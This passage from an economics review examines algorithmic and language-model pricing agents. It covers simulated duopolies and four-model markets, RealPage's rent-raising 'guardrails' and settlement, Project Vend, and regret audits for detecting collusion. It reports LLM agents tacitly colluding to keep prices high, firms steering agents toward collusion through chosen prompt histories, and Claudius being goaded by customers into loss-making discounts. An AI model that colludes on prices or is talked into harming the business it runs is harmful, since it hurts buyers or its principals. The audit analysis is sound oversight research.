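More collusion often meant less profit for the sellers overall, so buyers could face higher prices without the sellers gaining. GPT-5-mini's prices above the monopoly level had a similar effect. Compte's sellers would drop a bias that reduced their profits, but a firm that uses an off-the-shelf model may not know the model is biased, and can't remove the bias as easily as setting a number to zero.

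## Markets where sellers differ

Competing firms often use different pricing software, instructions or data, but most experiments so far pair identical agents. Compte's sellers can choose different biases. When only one adopts a mild bias, it earns more than before, but its rival gains even more. Studies from 2025 and 2026 vary other features of the sellers, and several report prices in enough detail to work out who profits when only one seller leans toward high prices.

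### Patient and impatient sellers

Keppo and colleagues ran their main experiments with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in a two-seller market that used Calvano and colleagues' demand formula. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for an impatient one. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. They ran each pairing ten times.

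Two patient sellers charged 1.80 on average, 22 percent above the Nash price of 1.47, while two impatient sellers charged the Nash price. When one seller was patient and the other impatient, they charged 1.62, 10 percent above the Nash price. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion. But 1.62 is close to 1.64, the midpoint between the prices of the two matched pairs. Making one seller impatient lowered the price, and the difference in patience seems to have had little further effect.

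Their GPT-5-mini results, covered earlier, give even less support to that conclusion. The mixed pair's price was 2.00, above the matched pairs' average of 1.68. Making one seller in the patient pair impatient lowered the price from 2.31 to 2.00 but raised each seller's profit from 0.24 to 0.333 per round.

In the DeepSeek run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller settled at 1.65 and the impatient one at 1.60. With the average prices of the matched pairs, the demand formula gives these profits per round:

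| Own instruction | Rival patient | Rival impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.327 | 0.264 |
| Impatient | 0.298 | 0.223 |

The patient seller earns 0.264, less than its impatient rival's 0.298 but 18 percent more than it would earn if both were impatient. A seller also earns more by being patient when its rival is patient. This matches the pattern Compte found for mild biases, although two of the four figures come from a single run.

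Punishment doesn't explain the mixed pair's prices. In Keppo and colleagues' theory, both sellers play grim trigger, with the Nash price as the permanent punishment. A seller has no reason to undercut if its discount factor is at least

(D − C)/(D − N)

where D is the profit from undercutting once, C the profit when both charge the high price and N the Nash profit. For the two-price game, with the monopoly price as the high one, this is 0.0304/0.145, or about 0.21. A seller with a discount factor of 0 always undercuts, so one impatient seller should be enough to bring prices down to Nash.

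Prices stayed higher partly because the most profitable reply to a high price is also fairly high. If one seller charges 1.65, a rival that cares only about the current round does best by charging 1.55. The first seller then earns 0.237, more than the Nash profit of 0.223, and the rival earns 0.301. So when products differ, a seller can gain from a mild bias toward high prices even if its rival is entirely selfish and never punishes anyone.

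### Unequal data and model size

Next, Keppo and colleagues made both sellers patient but let only one see the other's past prices. The average price fell to 1.58, 7 percent above Nash. In the run they describe, the uninformed seller stayed at 1.60. The informed seller tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55.

At those prices, the informed seller earns 0.277 and the other earns 0.248. The seller with the higher price again earns less than its rival but more than the Nash profit. The informed seller would earn 0.327 if its rival could see prices too, so it has a reason to share its own prices.

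The theory covers this case by adding ρ, the probability that the rival detects a price cut. The required discount factor becomes

(D − C)/[D − C + ρ·(C − N)]

With the same numbers, it is 0.21 if the rival detects every price cut, 0.73 if the rival detects one in ten, and 1 if the rival detects none. But the experiment didn't include a pair in which neither seller sees the other's prices, so the lower price may come from having less data in the market rather than from unequal data. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, hid rivals' prices from both sellers in a similar duopoly. This roughly halved the price increase above Nash, which suggests that the effect doesn't require unequal data.

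Differences in model size mattered least. A patient 32-billion-parameter agent and a patient 14-billion-parameter one reached an average price of 1.78, 21 percent above Nash, but took 458 rounds instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that sets the collusive price and the smaller one as its follower, but the prices in their example don't fit that description well. Over the first 344 rounds, the smaller model charged more on average, 1.89 against 1.82. At the end, the larger model was undercutting the smaller one, charging about 1.75 against 1.80. At those prices, the larger model earns 0.343 per round, slightly more than the monopoly profit, and the smaller one earns 0.300.

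### Different algorithms

When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. The lower final price averaged 1.51 (2 percent above the Nash equilibrium price) when the Q-learner was frozen and 1.58 (8 percent above) when it kept learning. The researchers suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm.

The type of algorithm may not have been responsible. Each Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, and trained Q-learners lose most of their high prices when paired with any agent they didn't train with, even another Q-learner. Those that keep learning need tens of thousands of rounds to recover, and these runs lasted only 1,000.

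In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) avoid part of this problem by also testing identical pairs of newer algorithms. Two Q-learners reached a profit gain of about 0.6. Two deep Q-networks, which replace the table of Q-values with a neural network, reached about 0.1. Two agents using PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, stayed near 0. Pairing a deep Q-network with a PPO agent made high prices even less likely. The choice of algorithm had a larger effect than mixing, since each neural-network method was already close to competitive when paired with itself.

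Deng and colleagues also gave two Q-learners different learning rates. The faster learner tended to charge less and earn more, most clearly when the rates were 0.5 and 0.01. The slower learner earns less at its higher price because it takes longer to respond when its rival undercuts it.

### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that three patient sellers charged 36 percent above the competitive level, four charged 11 percent above it and five only 3 percent. These figures all use the Nash price for two sellers, although the Nash price falls as sellers enter. The demand formula gives the correct benchmarks:

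| Sellers | Price reached | Nash price | Increase above Nash | Share of the distance to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. With five sellers, prices never settled, and the reported 3 percent is based on the lowest price in the last round, so the average price was higher. Adding sellers beyond three weakens collusion, but five sellers are much further from competition than the 3 percent suggests.

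### Four language models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market, using the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The sellers could not communicate, and Lee prompted them to maximise long-run profit. Lee tested eleven combinations of models: all four sellers using the same model, two using one model and two using another, and each using a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

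Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The profit gain averaged 0.40 in markets with a single model and 0.31 in mixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was highest, at 0.92, with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, but was only 0.02 with one seller of each kind.

Lee traces much of the difference to the first 30 rounds. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price, and prices then fell. After round 30, Gemini changed its price in only 8 percent of rounds and Claude in 3 percent, so prices mostly stayed where they had stopped falling. Markets with two Gemini sellers started at higher prices and usually settled at higher ones.

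GPT disrupted the market in a different way, because it kept adjusting its prices. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Four GPT sellers had a negative profit gain because they charged too much, with an average price of 2.62.

Lee's results can also show which model an owner would choose. Suppose one owner runs two of the four sellers and another owner runs the other two. These are the profit gains of the first owner's sellers:

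| Own model | Rival uses Gemini | Rival uses Claude | Rival uses DeepSeek | Rival uses GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | **0.88** | **0.59** | **0.52** |
| Claude | **0.95** | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

Gemini does the most to keep prices high, and it is the best choice against every rival except another Gemini. Against Claude or DeepSeek, it earns less than the rival but more than any other model would earn in its place. Claude is the best choice against Gemini, so if each owner picked the best model against the other's, they would end up with one Gemini and one Claude, the most collusive of the eleven markets. Two Gemini sellers do worse because four of their 20 runs got stuck at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earns less than half the Nash profit.

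The gap between 0.88 and 0.79 is small for 20 runs, so the exact equilibrium is uncertain. Gemini's advantage over DeepSeek against a DeepSeek rival is larger, 0.59 versus 0.24, but in this calculation two sellers switch models together. When only one of the four sellers used Gemini, its profit gain was 0.09. That market also included a GPT seller, so Lee's design doesn't show whether a single high-priced seller among three steady rivals would gain.

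### How much undercutting a high-priced seller can bear

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small gap gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely responded. After round 30, it lowered its price only 22 percent of the time when a rival had newly undercut it.

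This resembles the over-lenient agent in Compte's prisoner's dilemma, whose bias of 0.08 left it with half the payoff from mutual defection. Gemini did much better because its rivals undercut it by only a few cents and it kept many of its customers. A rival that undercut Gemini by more could take more of them. Lee calculates that if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while three others hold the monopoly price, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and theirs fall to 0.08, the Nash level. None of the four models exploited Gemini this way, and Lee didn't test a rival designed to do so.

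The risk is greater when products are identical and the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Bichler and colleagues studied this case with two language models as sellers. One received the full record of past prices and set a single price each round. The other received a summary and gave a probability for each possible price, and the program used these probabilities to draw its price. In the last 100 of 300 rounds, the first seller always charged the highest price allowed. The second matched it in two-thirds of those rounds and undercut it slightly in the rest. Their joint profit was 98 percent of the monopoly level, and the second seller received 66 percent of that joint profit.

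The high-priced seller thus earned about a third of the monopoly profit, but would have earned almost nothing under competition. In another market, its rival took 86 percent. With a different model and reasoning switched on, the seller reading the full record took 96 percent. These are single runs, so they show that very unequal splits can occur but not which type of seller will usually earn more.

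Some language models eventually stop holding a high price when a competitor undercuts them. Bichler and colleagues paired one with a standard learning program that calculates what every price would have earned. The program priced one or two steps below the language model for about 200 rounds, until the language model abandoned its high price and both sellers' prices fell. Over the whole run, the program took 71 percent of the profit. The language model behaved more like Compte's moderately biased agent than his over-lenient one, but the moderately biased agent needs only a few rounds to react.

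A language model that revised its prices every 25 rounds earned 71 to 72 percent of the joint profit over 2,000 rounds against four slower learning programs, with ten runs per opponent. Here the language model undercut the learning programs, which hadn't yet found the competitive price.

### Keeping the same rival

Sellers on a platform may also differ in how long they face each other. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested this with four Q-learning agents in Calvano and colleagues' duopoly. In each 8,000-round run, either the agents kept the same rivals throughout or the researchers reshuffled the pairs about every 50 rounds. The researchers also varied whether agents could see their rival's last price and whether they could exchange short messages. Each agent had a small language model attached, but set its price using its table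 of Q-values.

In a preregistered test, keeping the same rival raised the profit gain by 0.27 on average and increased it in all 20 comparisons. The settled price rose by 17 percent of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price, or about 0.08.

The effect was at least as large when agents could not see their rival's price, with lasting pairs settling at 1.66 and reshuffled ones at 1.58. Trained agents can't respond to a price cut they can't see, so punishment cannot explain the difference. In 80 percent of tests on the lasting pairs, a seller could immediately raise its profit by cutting its price by about nine cents, and its rival didn't react. During training, steady undercutting would still have lowered the rival's Q-values, but that is a much slower response than a price war.

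When agents could see prices, the evidence that they punished price cuts was inconclusive. The researchers forced one agent to cut its price and compared its rival's response with that of a seller that simply chooses the most profitable price each round. Such a seller would also cut its price, and this cut accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in most conditions. By the end of training, agents clearly benefited from staying in the same pair only when prices were hidden, where the difference in profit gain was 0.52. When prices were visible, the difference was 0.15 and the margin of error included zero.

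Arslan and colleagues suspect the cause is spontaneous coupling, in which the estimates of two agents that keep meeting rise and fall together. An agent that keeps changing rivals has less shared experience with any one of them. In a version with only two agents, where reshuffling can't change the rival, the effect disappeared. Giving each agent about three permanent rivals instead of one also removed most of it. But these tests don't rule out the possibility that an agent with several rivals learns the best reply to their average behaviour.

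They repeated the comparison with language models not trained in the market. When the prompt left out the rival's price, two sizes of Qwen2.5 earned more with a lasting rival than with reshuffled ones, but mainly because the reshuffled agents priced very low. Two models from other developers charged high prices either way.

Compte's biased agents always face the same rival, and much of a biased seller's gain comes from cooperation with that rival. If a platform reshuffled the pairs, some of the cooperation a biased seller prompted in its rival would go to that rival's next partner instead. No one has tested whether a bias would still benefit the seller in that case.

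### Owners who choose a trained agent

A firm could also decide which trained agent to use and how fast it should keep learning. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, treat this choice as a game between two owners. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting pricing rules by how well they did with their training partner and against a rival that exploited them as fully as possible. This gave three groups:

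- competitive rules, which had colluded little in training
- exploitable rules, which had colluded but did badly against the exploiting rival
- robust rules, which did well in both tests

An owner either picked a group and a learning rate (0.5, 0.05 or 0.005) or started the agent from random Q-values with a learning rate of 0.5. The agent then played 10,000 rounds against an unfamiliar rival, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

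When both sellers have a unit cost of 1, in one equilibrium both owners choose an exploitable rule with the fastest learning rate, and the profit gain is about 0.70. In another equilibrium, the owners choose at random between that combination and robust rules, most of which learn more slowly, and the profit gain is about 0.50. An exploitable rule with slow learning is not a rational choice, because rivals can take advantage of it for too long. This fits Compte's results, in which a mild bias was most profitable at a learning rate of 0.5. In both experiments, leaning toward high prices is profitable if the agent can stop quickly.

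Robust rules became more attractive when the agents had only 3,000 rounds, since these rules work well from the start. Pessimistic starting values had a similar effect. When owners could choose between optimistic and pessimistic values, in equilibrium they chose robust rules with pessimistic values, and collusion fell. An optimistic agent with an exploitable rule did well against the average rival but lost too much against these cautious agents.

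Unequal costs had the strongest effect. When one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, the low-cost owner chose competitive rules, usually with very slow learning. The high-cost owner mostly chose robust rules, also with very slow learning. Collusion did not last, because the low-cost seller gained more by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 0.76 with a much larger cost difference, but their sellers trained together with fixed, identical settings. Cost differences may therefore protect buyers better than the original experiment suggested, at least when firms choose their algorithms for their own profit.

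Luo and colleagues also let owners choose what to put in a language model's prompt before it played its rival. In a short game of 50 rounds with four possible prices, GPT-5-mini mostly priced competitively when it had no record of earlier play. It came close to full collusion if its prompt included a record of play against a robust Q-learner, or a record of play against a tit-for-tat seller, which copies its rival's last move, together with advice to predict the rival and respond to it. Each choice was an equilibrium when both owners made it. The agent with the tit-for-tat record could also return to high prices with some rivals after a long spell of competition. A firm could thus incline its agent toward high prices by choosing which past games to show it, without mentioning prices or collusion in its instructions.

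## Pricing software and AI sellers in use

Researchers know how each simulated seller picks its price because they wrote the program or the prompt, but with software in commercial use, outsiders usually see only the prices. The main evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, apartment rents in the United States, and a small shop that Anthropic let its model Claude run. Only the rent software's pricing method has a detailed public description, which comes from a government lawsuit against the company that sells the software.

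### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, according to trade publications that Clark and Ershov cite. Nobody outside the industry knew which stations had bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from how the stations behaved. They looked for structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes) in markers of algorithmic pricing. For example, a station that abruptly began to change its price much more often would look like an adopter. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method but doesn't prove that any particular station used the software.

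A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt for reasons that also affect its margin, such as a new competitor nearby. The researchers dealt with this by using the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters. These affect whether a station adopts but should have little to do with conditions on its street. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the other researchers reported these effects on margins:

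| Market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Stations with local competitors | +9% |
| Stations without local competitors | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The most informative result is that margins did not rise at stations without competitors. They should have risen there too if the cause was better demand prediction by the software, or other profitable changes the brands made at the same time. The software more likely raised margins by weakening competition.

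In Calvano and colleagues' duopoly, a margin 28 percent above the Nash level would mean a price of about 1.61, below the roughly 1.77 that their agents typically reached. The comparison is rough, because the stations may already have been charging more than the Nash price before they adopted pricing software. The researchers will also have misclassified some stations, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

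Margins rose too quickly for ordinary Q-learners starting from scratch at the pump to have caused the increase. The researchers were reporting higher margins by 2020, so the increase took at most three years to appear. Calvano and colleagues' agents would need about eight years, even if they changed prices every five minutes. Frick's faster neural-network agents would need about six months at that speed, and a supplier could also have trained its software in advance.

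The study also can't show what kind of algorithm raised the margins, because the researchers saw prices but not the software or its settings. The results would fit two programs that punish undercutting or, at least in some conditions, two programs biased toward high prices. In Compte's prisoner's dilemma with a slow learning rate, biasing both agents nearly doubled their payoffs, while biasing only one changed almost nothing. But in his market with seven prices, a single biased seller raised both sellers' profits, which doesn't match the German duopolies where only one station adopted the software. Competing stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier.

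### How RealPage's software recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. By its own estimate it controls at least 80 percent of the US market for such software. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) contains the amended complaint and a proposed settlement. The complaint quotes many of RealPage's internal documents, but the company settled with the federal government before a trial could test the allegations.

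The complaint focuses on two similar products, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. For the newer product, RealPage trained models of supply and demand on millions of leases and retrained them three or four times a year. Every night, the software used a building's records to forecast vacancies and applications. If leasing for a floor plan (a group of similar apartments) was ahead of or behind the forecast, the software recommended a new rent. It set the size of the change by estimating how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each rent. It could also recommend an increase when leasing matched the forecast, if competitors' rents had gone up.

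Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one by one, with a business reason for each. A pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee, reviewed the rejections and could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. Landlords could also have recommendations accepted automatically, within default limits of a 3 percent change in a day and 8 percent in a week.

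RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1 percent of it. By that measure, landlords accepted 40 to 50 percent of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. The Justice Department argues that this understates the software's influence, because more than 85 percent of final rents were within 5 percent of the recommendation. But the wider measure is weak evidence of influence, because it can include recommendations that managers ignored. If the software recommends a 3 percent increase and the manager keeps the old rent, that rent is still within 5 percent of the recommendation.

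### Features that resisted rent cuts

The Justice Department describes four "guardrails", rules that adjusted the recommendation during or after the calculation. It calls them "one-way ratchets" because they raised rents or limited cuts.

The governor comes closest to an action bias. When the software calculated that the day's best rent would bring in more revenue than the day before, it recommended that rent, sometimes capping the increase at 5 percent. When it calculated that the best rent would bring in less than the day before, it recommended the recent average rent instead. If the best rent alternated between $1,500 on strong days and $1,450 on weak ones, the recommendation would average $1,475 without the governor but stay at about $1,500 with it, even though the demand estimates were the same. The Justice Department doesn't explain how long the governor could hold a rent up once demand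 had settled at a lower level.

The hard floor stopped the software from recommending less than a smoothed version of the lowest rent among a building's competitors, though the software could exceed the corresponding maximum. Unlike Compte's small bonus, the floor worked as an unlimited penalty on rents below it, so no evidence about demand could make the software recommend one.

Revenue protection applied when the software predicted that a landlord could not fill its target number of apartments. Suppose a landlord wants 16 new leases, but the software predicts only 12 at $1,500, the lowest rent it may recommend, and 11 at $1,700. It would drop the target and recommend $1,700, because 11 leases at that rent bring in $18,700 a month, more than the $18,000 from 12 leases at $1,500.

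This may not have been a bias. If the estimates were right and the landlord cared only about revenue, the higher rent was the better choice, and RealPage used this argument to defend the feature to a dissatisfied landlord. But one of RealPage's data scientists wrote that "the model really wants to reduce rent but is prevented from doing so", and landlords could not switch the feature off.

The last guardrail, sold-out mode, applied once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy. The software then recommended the highest rent that any competitor charged, even if the landlord had been charging far less. Before 2022, it had recommended 95 percent of the highest rent the landlord had recently achieved for that floor plan.

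These rules make RealPage's software the clearest known example of a deployed bias toward high prices. The rules' effect on rents is unknown. One landlord told RealPage it had raised its rents by more than 25 percent within eleven months of adopting YieldStar, but that figure reflects the whole product, not just these rules, and has no comparison group.

The bias is also separate from the better-known allegation that RealPage used landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors. The Justice Department says each guardrail also drew on that data, and the hard floor plainly did. But the governor's bias toward increases would work with only a landlord's own records, as sold-out mode did before 2022, so a ban on sharing data would not have removed the bias by itself.

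### What RealPage had to change

The settlement of November 2025 deals with the guardrails directly. The Justice Department gave RealPage 180 days to change most of the features below:

| Feature | Before | Under the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Passed on increases but held back cuts | Limits must be the same in both directions, and the landlord sets them |
| Hard floor | Recommendations could go above the market range but not below it | Landlords must be able to allow equal movement below and above the range |
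| Revenue protection | Reduced the target number of leases when demand was weak | Banned, except for rounding |
| Sold-out mode | Raised the rent to the highest competitor's | Allowed, using only the building's own information |
| Automatic acceptance | Came with default limits | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Rejecting a recommendation | Required a reason and could lead to a dispute | RealPage may not discourage it |

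RealPage had to remove revenue protection and make the governor and the price range symmetrical, but sold-out mode can still push rents in one direction. Returning to the pre-2022 version of that mode, which was based on the floor plan's own highest rent, would apparently comply.

The judgment defines the governor as a percentage limit on how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's, which is narrower than the complaint's definition. A rule that let rents rise but replaced every cut with the recent average would probably still break the symmetry requirement. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the new price-range rule as eliminating the difference between floor and ceiling, but the judgment requires RealPage to let landlords choose equal movement and doesn't clearly require landlords to choose it.

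The complaint describes another asymmetry that the judgment's rules on software features don't mention. When many leases were due to end in the same month, the software raised the rent on new leases ending that month, to avoid too many vacancies at once. It never lowered the rent on leases ending in months with few vacancies. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data for this, but those rules don't require it to add matching discounts.

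Equal limits also allow a bias toward holding a price. A landlord that allowed changes of only 1 percent a day would raise its rent slowly when demand grew and cut it slowly when demand fell, which could keep rents high for a while after a boom. The judgment restrains RealPage but not a landlord's own preferences, so a landlord that thinks rent cuts start price wars can still reject every recommended cut. Compte's sellers adopt their biases because they earn more that way, and a rule against biased software wouldn't remove that incentive.

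In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement's terms would prevent RealPage from setting common pricing rules for competing landlords. The government replied that the settlement fully resolves the problem, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). In a July filing in the case against one of the landlords, the Justice Department (2026) described the RealPage judgment as entered, meaning the court has approved it.

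The judgment also bars the software, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from active leases.

RealPage denies wrongdoing. In National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the company's side complains of "a great deal of misinformation" about the software. The federal settlement includes no penalty, finding or admission, as Multifamily Dive reported. Stephen Weissman, a lawyer, said the deal was necessary to avoid protracted litigation. In October 2026, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in renters' own cases against RealPage and about 50 large landlords, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. These settlements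 don't establish how the guardrails affected rents either. A trial might still do so, because several states have told the court that the federal deal doesn't end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

### A language model that gave discounts

Language models have much less of a record as real sellers. The best-documented case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

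Claudius lost money during the month-long first phase, when it sold goods below cost and handed out discounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) adds that employees goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

A likely reason is that developers train these models to help the person they are talking to. For Claudius, that person was a customer who wanted a lower price. The GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment faced a rival but never spoke to a customer. So a model's training might lower its prices when the prompt presents a customer and raise them when it presents a competitor. No experiment has tested this by giving the same model a customer and a competitor at once.

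In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a supervisor, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but calls the results mixed. This is a before-and-after comparison of one shop, so the supervisor may not account for the whole change. Still, a firm that wants to change an agent's bias can add a second agent to check its decisions instead of retraining the first.

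Project Vend is very weak evidence about market prices. The customers were mostly colleagues of the people running the experiment, and some enjoyed getting the agent to make bad deals. The published results don't show how the agent would respond if a competing shop undercut it.

Anthropic's product page *Claude for commerce* also advertises a language-model agent for retailers that catches "price drift" and drafts promotions, with limits on its authority over refunds and a way to pass decisions to a human. The page doesn't show how many retailers use the agent or whether they let it choose prices. An agent that corrects prices that have drifted from a firm's list might only be enforcing the firm's own decisions. For now, the evidence that language models raise prices comes from simulated markets.

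### How these systems differ from simulated agents

The petrol study reveals too little about the software to compare it feature by feature. The other two systems differ from Compte's biased agents in most respects:

| | Compte's agents | RealPage before the settlement | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Only the Q-values | Up to two or three years of leases | Written notes |
| Exploration | A random choice in 10 percent of rounds | No known random trials | No known random trials |
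| Price changes | Every round | Daily recommendations | At any time |
| Approval | None | A property manager, unless acceptance was automatic | An AI supervisor in the second phase |

RealPage's longer memory let it respond to competitors in ways that Compte's agents can't. When a building's competitors raised their rents, the lowest rent the software would recommend for that building also rose. One landlord's increase could therefore raise a competitor's minimum, and the competitor's next increase could raise the first landlord's. The Justice Department describes a feedback effect of this kind among users of the software. Under the judgment, the software can still react to competitors' publicly advertised rents.

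The lack of random trials could make a bias harder to correct. Compte's agents keep learning about low prices through random trials, whereas RealPage's software estimated demand from leases that landlords had signed. If the guardrails kept rents from falling, those leases would contain little evidence about how many tenants a lower rent would attract. Some evidence will have come from managers who overrode the software and landlords who didn't use it. But some of those low rents would have been at buildings that had trouble finding tenants, which could make rent cuts look less effective than they were.

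Rents also change far too slowly for the kind of learning in Compte's experiments. At one price a day, his shorter runs of 10,000 rounds would take 27 years and his longer ones 274. At that pace, a biased pair of landlords could not learn its way out of a Q-trap in any practical amount of time. The guardrails didn't depend on such learning, because they changed the recommendation on the first day. Den Boer and colleagues' objection that Q-learners take too long to collude therefore does not defend software whose designers have built the bias in.

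For the same reason, we can't use Compte's payoff tables to judge whether a landlord would profit from such a bias. Apartments differ, though, as products do in Calvano and colleagues' market, so a landlord might gain from a moderately high rent even if its competitors undercut it. But several landlords complained that the software wasn't cutting rents enough to fill their buildings, so for them the bias may have been too strong.

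The simulations don't include human approval. A manager can correct a biased recommendation, and by RealPage's own measure more than half of final rents differed from the recommendation by over 1 percent. But the approval process can also add bias. If a manager would give up $20 of rent to avoid writing a justification and arguing with an adviser, the manager will reject a recommendation only when a different rent seems at least $20 better. This has the same effect as adding a $20 bonus to the value of whatever rent the software recommends. The judgment bars RealPage from discouraging rejections this way, but a landlord can still set wide limits for automatic acceptance and leave most decisions to the software.

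## Whether auditors and courts can reach a biased pricing agent

Compte warns that equilibrium biases pose a challenge to regulators because they "may be hard to detect for an outsider", but he doesn't test this. An outsider who sees only prices and sales probably can't tell whether an agent's program adds a bonus to high prices. But the same data may show that the agent kept passing up profitable price cuts, and a regulator could object to that without knowing the cause. The regulator may also lack the legal power to act, because competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and each of Compte's sellers chooses its bias alone.

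### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that uses only one seller's data. For each price the seller charged, an auditor takes the rounds in which it charged that price and asks whether some other price would have earned more in those same rounds, given what rivals were charging. The average gain per round from the best replacements is the seller's calibrated regret, also known as swap regret or internal regret. If T is the number of rounds, c the unit cost and x(p) the quantity sold at price p in a given round, the gain from replacing p with q is

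(1/T) · sum over the rounds at price p of [(q − c)·x(q) − (p − c)·x(p)]

The auditor picks the best q for each p and adds up the gains. If a seller learns to respond well to its market, its regret should fall toward zero. Hartline and colleagues count such a seller as not colluding, whatever its rivals do.

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with that of the best single price, a measure called external regret. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass it. In their example, the seller recognises buyers who don't value either product highly. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

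The auditor can't see what would have sold at prices the seller didn't charge, so the seller has to charge other prices at random now and then and record the probabilities. If the seller had a 1 in 70 chance of charging some price and sold 0.7 units when it did, the auditor counts 0.7 × 70 = 49 units for that price in that round, and none in the rounds when the seller charged something else. The average over many rounds estimates how much the seller would have sold per round at that price. Compte's agents already randomize as required, charging each price in his seven-price market with a probability of at least 1 in 70.

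### Whether a biased agent would fail

In Compte's prisoner's dilemma, a seller that cooperated could have earned 0.5 more by defecting if its rival cooperated, and 1.5 more if its rival defected. Its regret is therefore 0.5 times the share of rounds in which both cooperated, plus 1.5 times the share in which it cooperated alone. Compte's reported shares give these values:

| Biases | First seller's regret | Second seller's regret |
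|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.04 and 0 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.08 and 0 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

Two sellers that always preferred to defect would have a regret of about 0.07, because their random trials make them cooperate in 5 percent of rounds. The pair with the equilibrium bias of 0.04 has more than six times that regret, equal to 27 percent of its profit. An auditor with enough data could easily fail both sellers.

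A bias of only 0.04 can have this effect because the agent adds it to Q-values, so it can outweigh a steady loss of up to 0.8 per round. The audit measures the loss per round, so even a small bias in the program can look large in the data.

But Compte is right that the bias is hard to see from outside, and the audit doesn't identify it. Two unbiased agents also have more regret than competitive sellers would, and an auditor can't tell from the figure alone how much of it comes from a bonus, poor learning or a rule for punishing rivals.

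The last row of the table is a problem for regulators because the seller with a bias of 0.08 looks far worse than its rival, even though the rival is exploiting it. Hartline (2026) accepts results like this in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. A seller that sets a high price in the hope that others will follow looks the same in the data as one that charges too much out of ignorance. Hartline classes both as uncompetitive, but counts a rival as competitive if it responds as profitably as possible.

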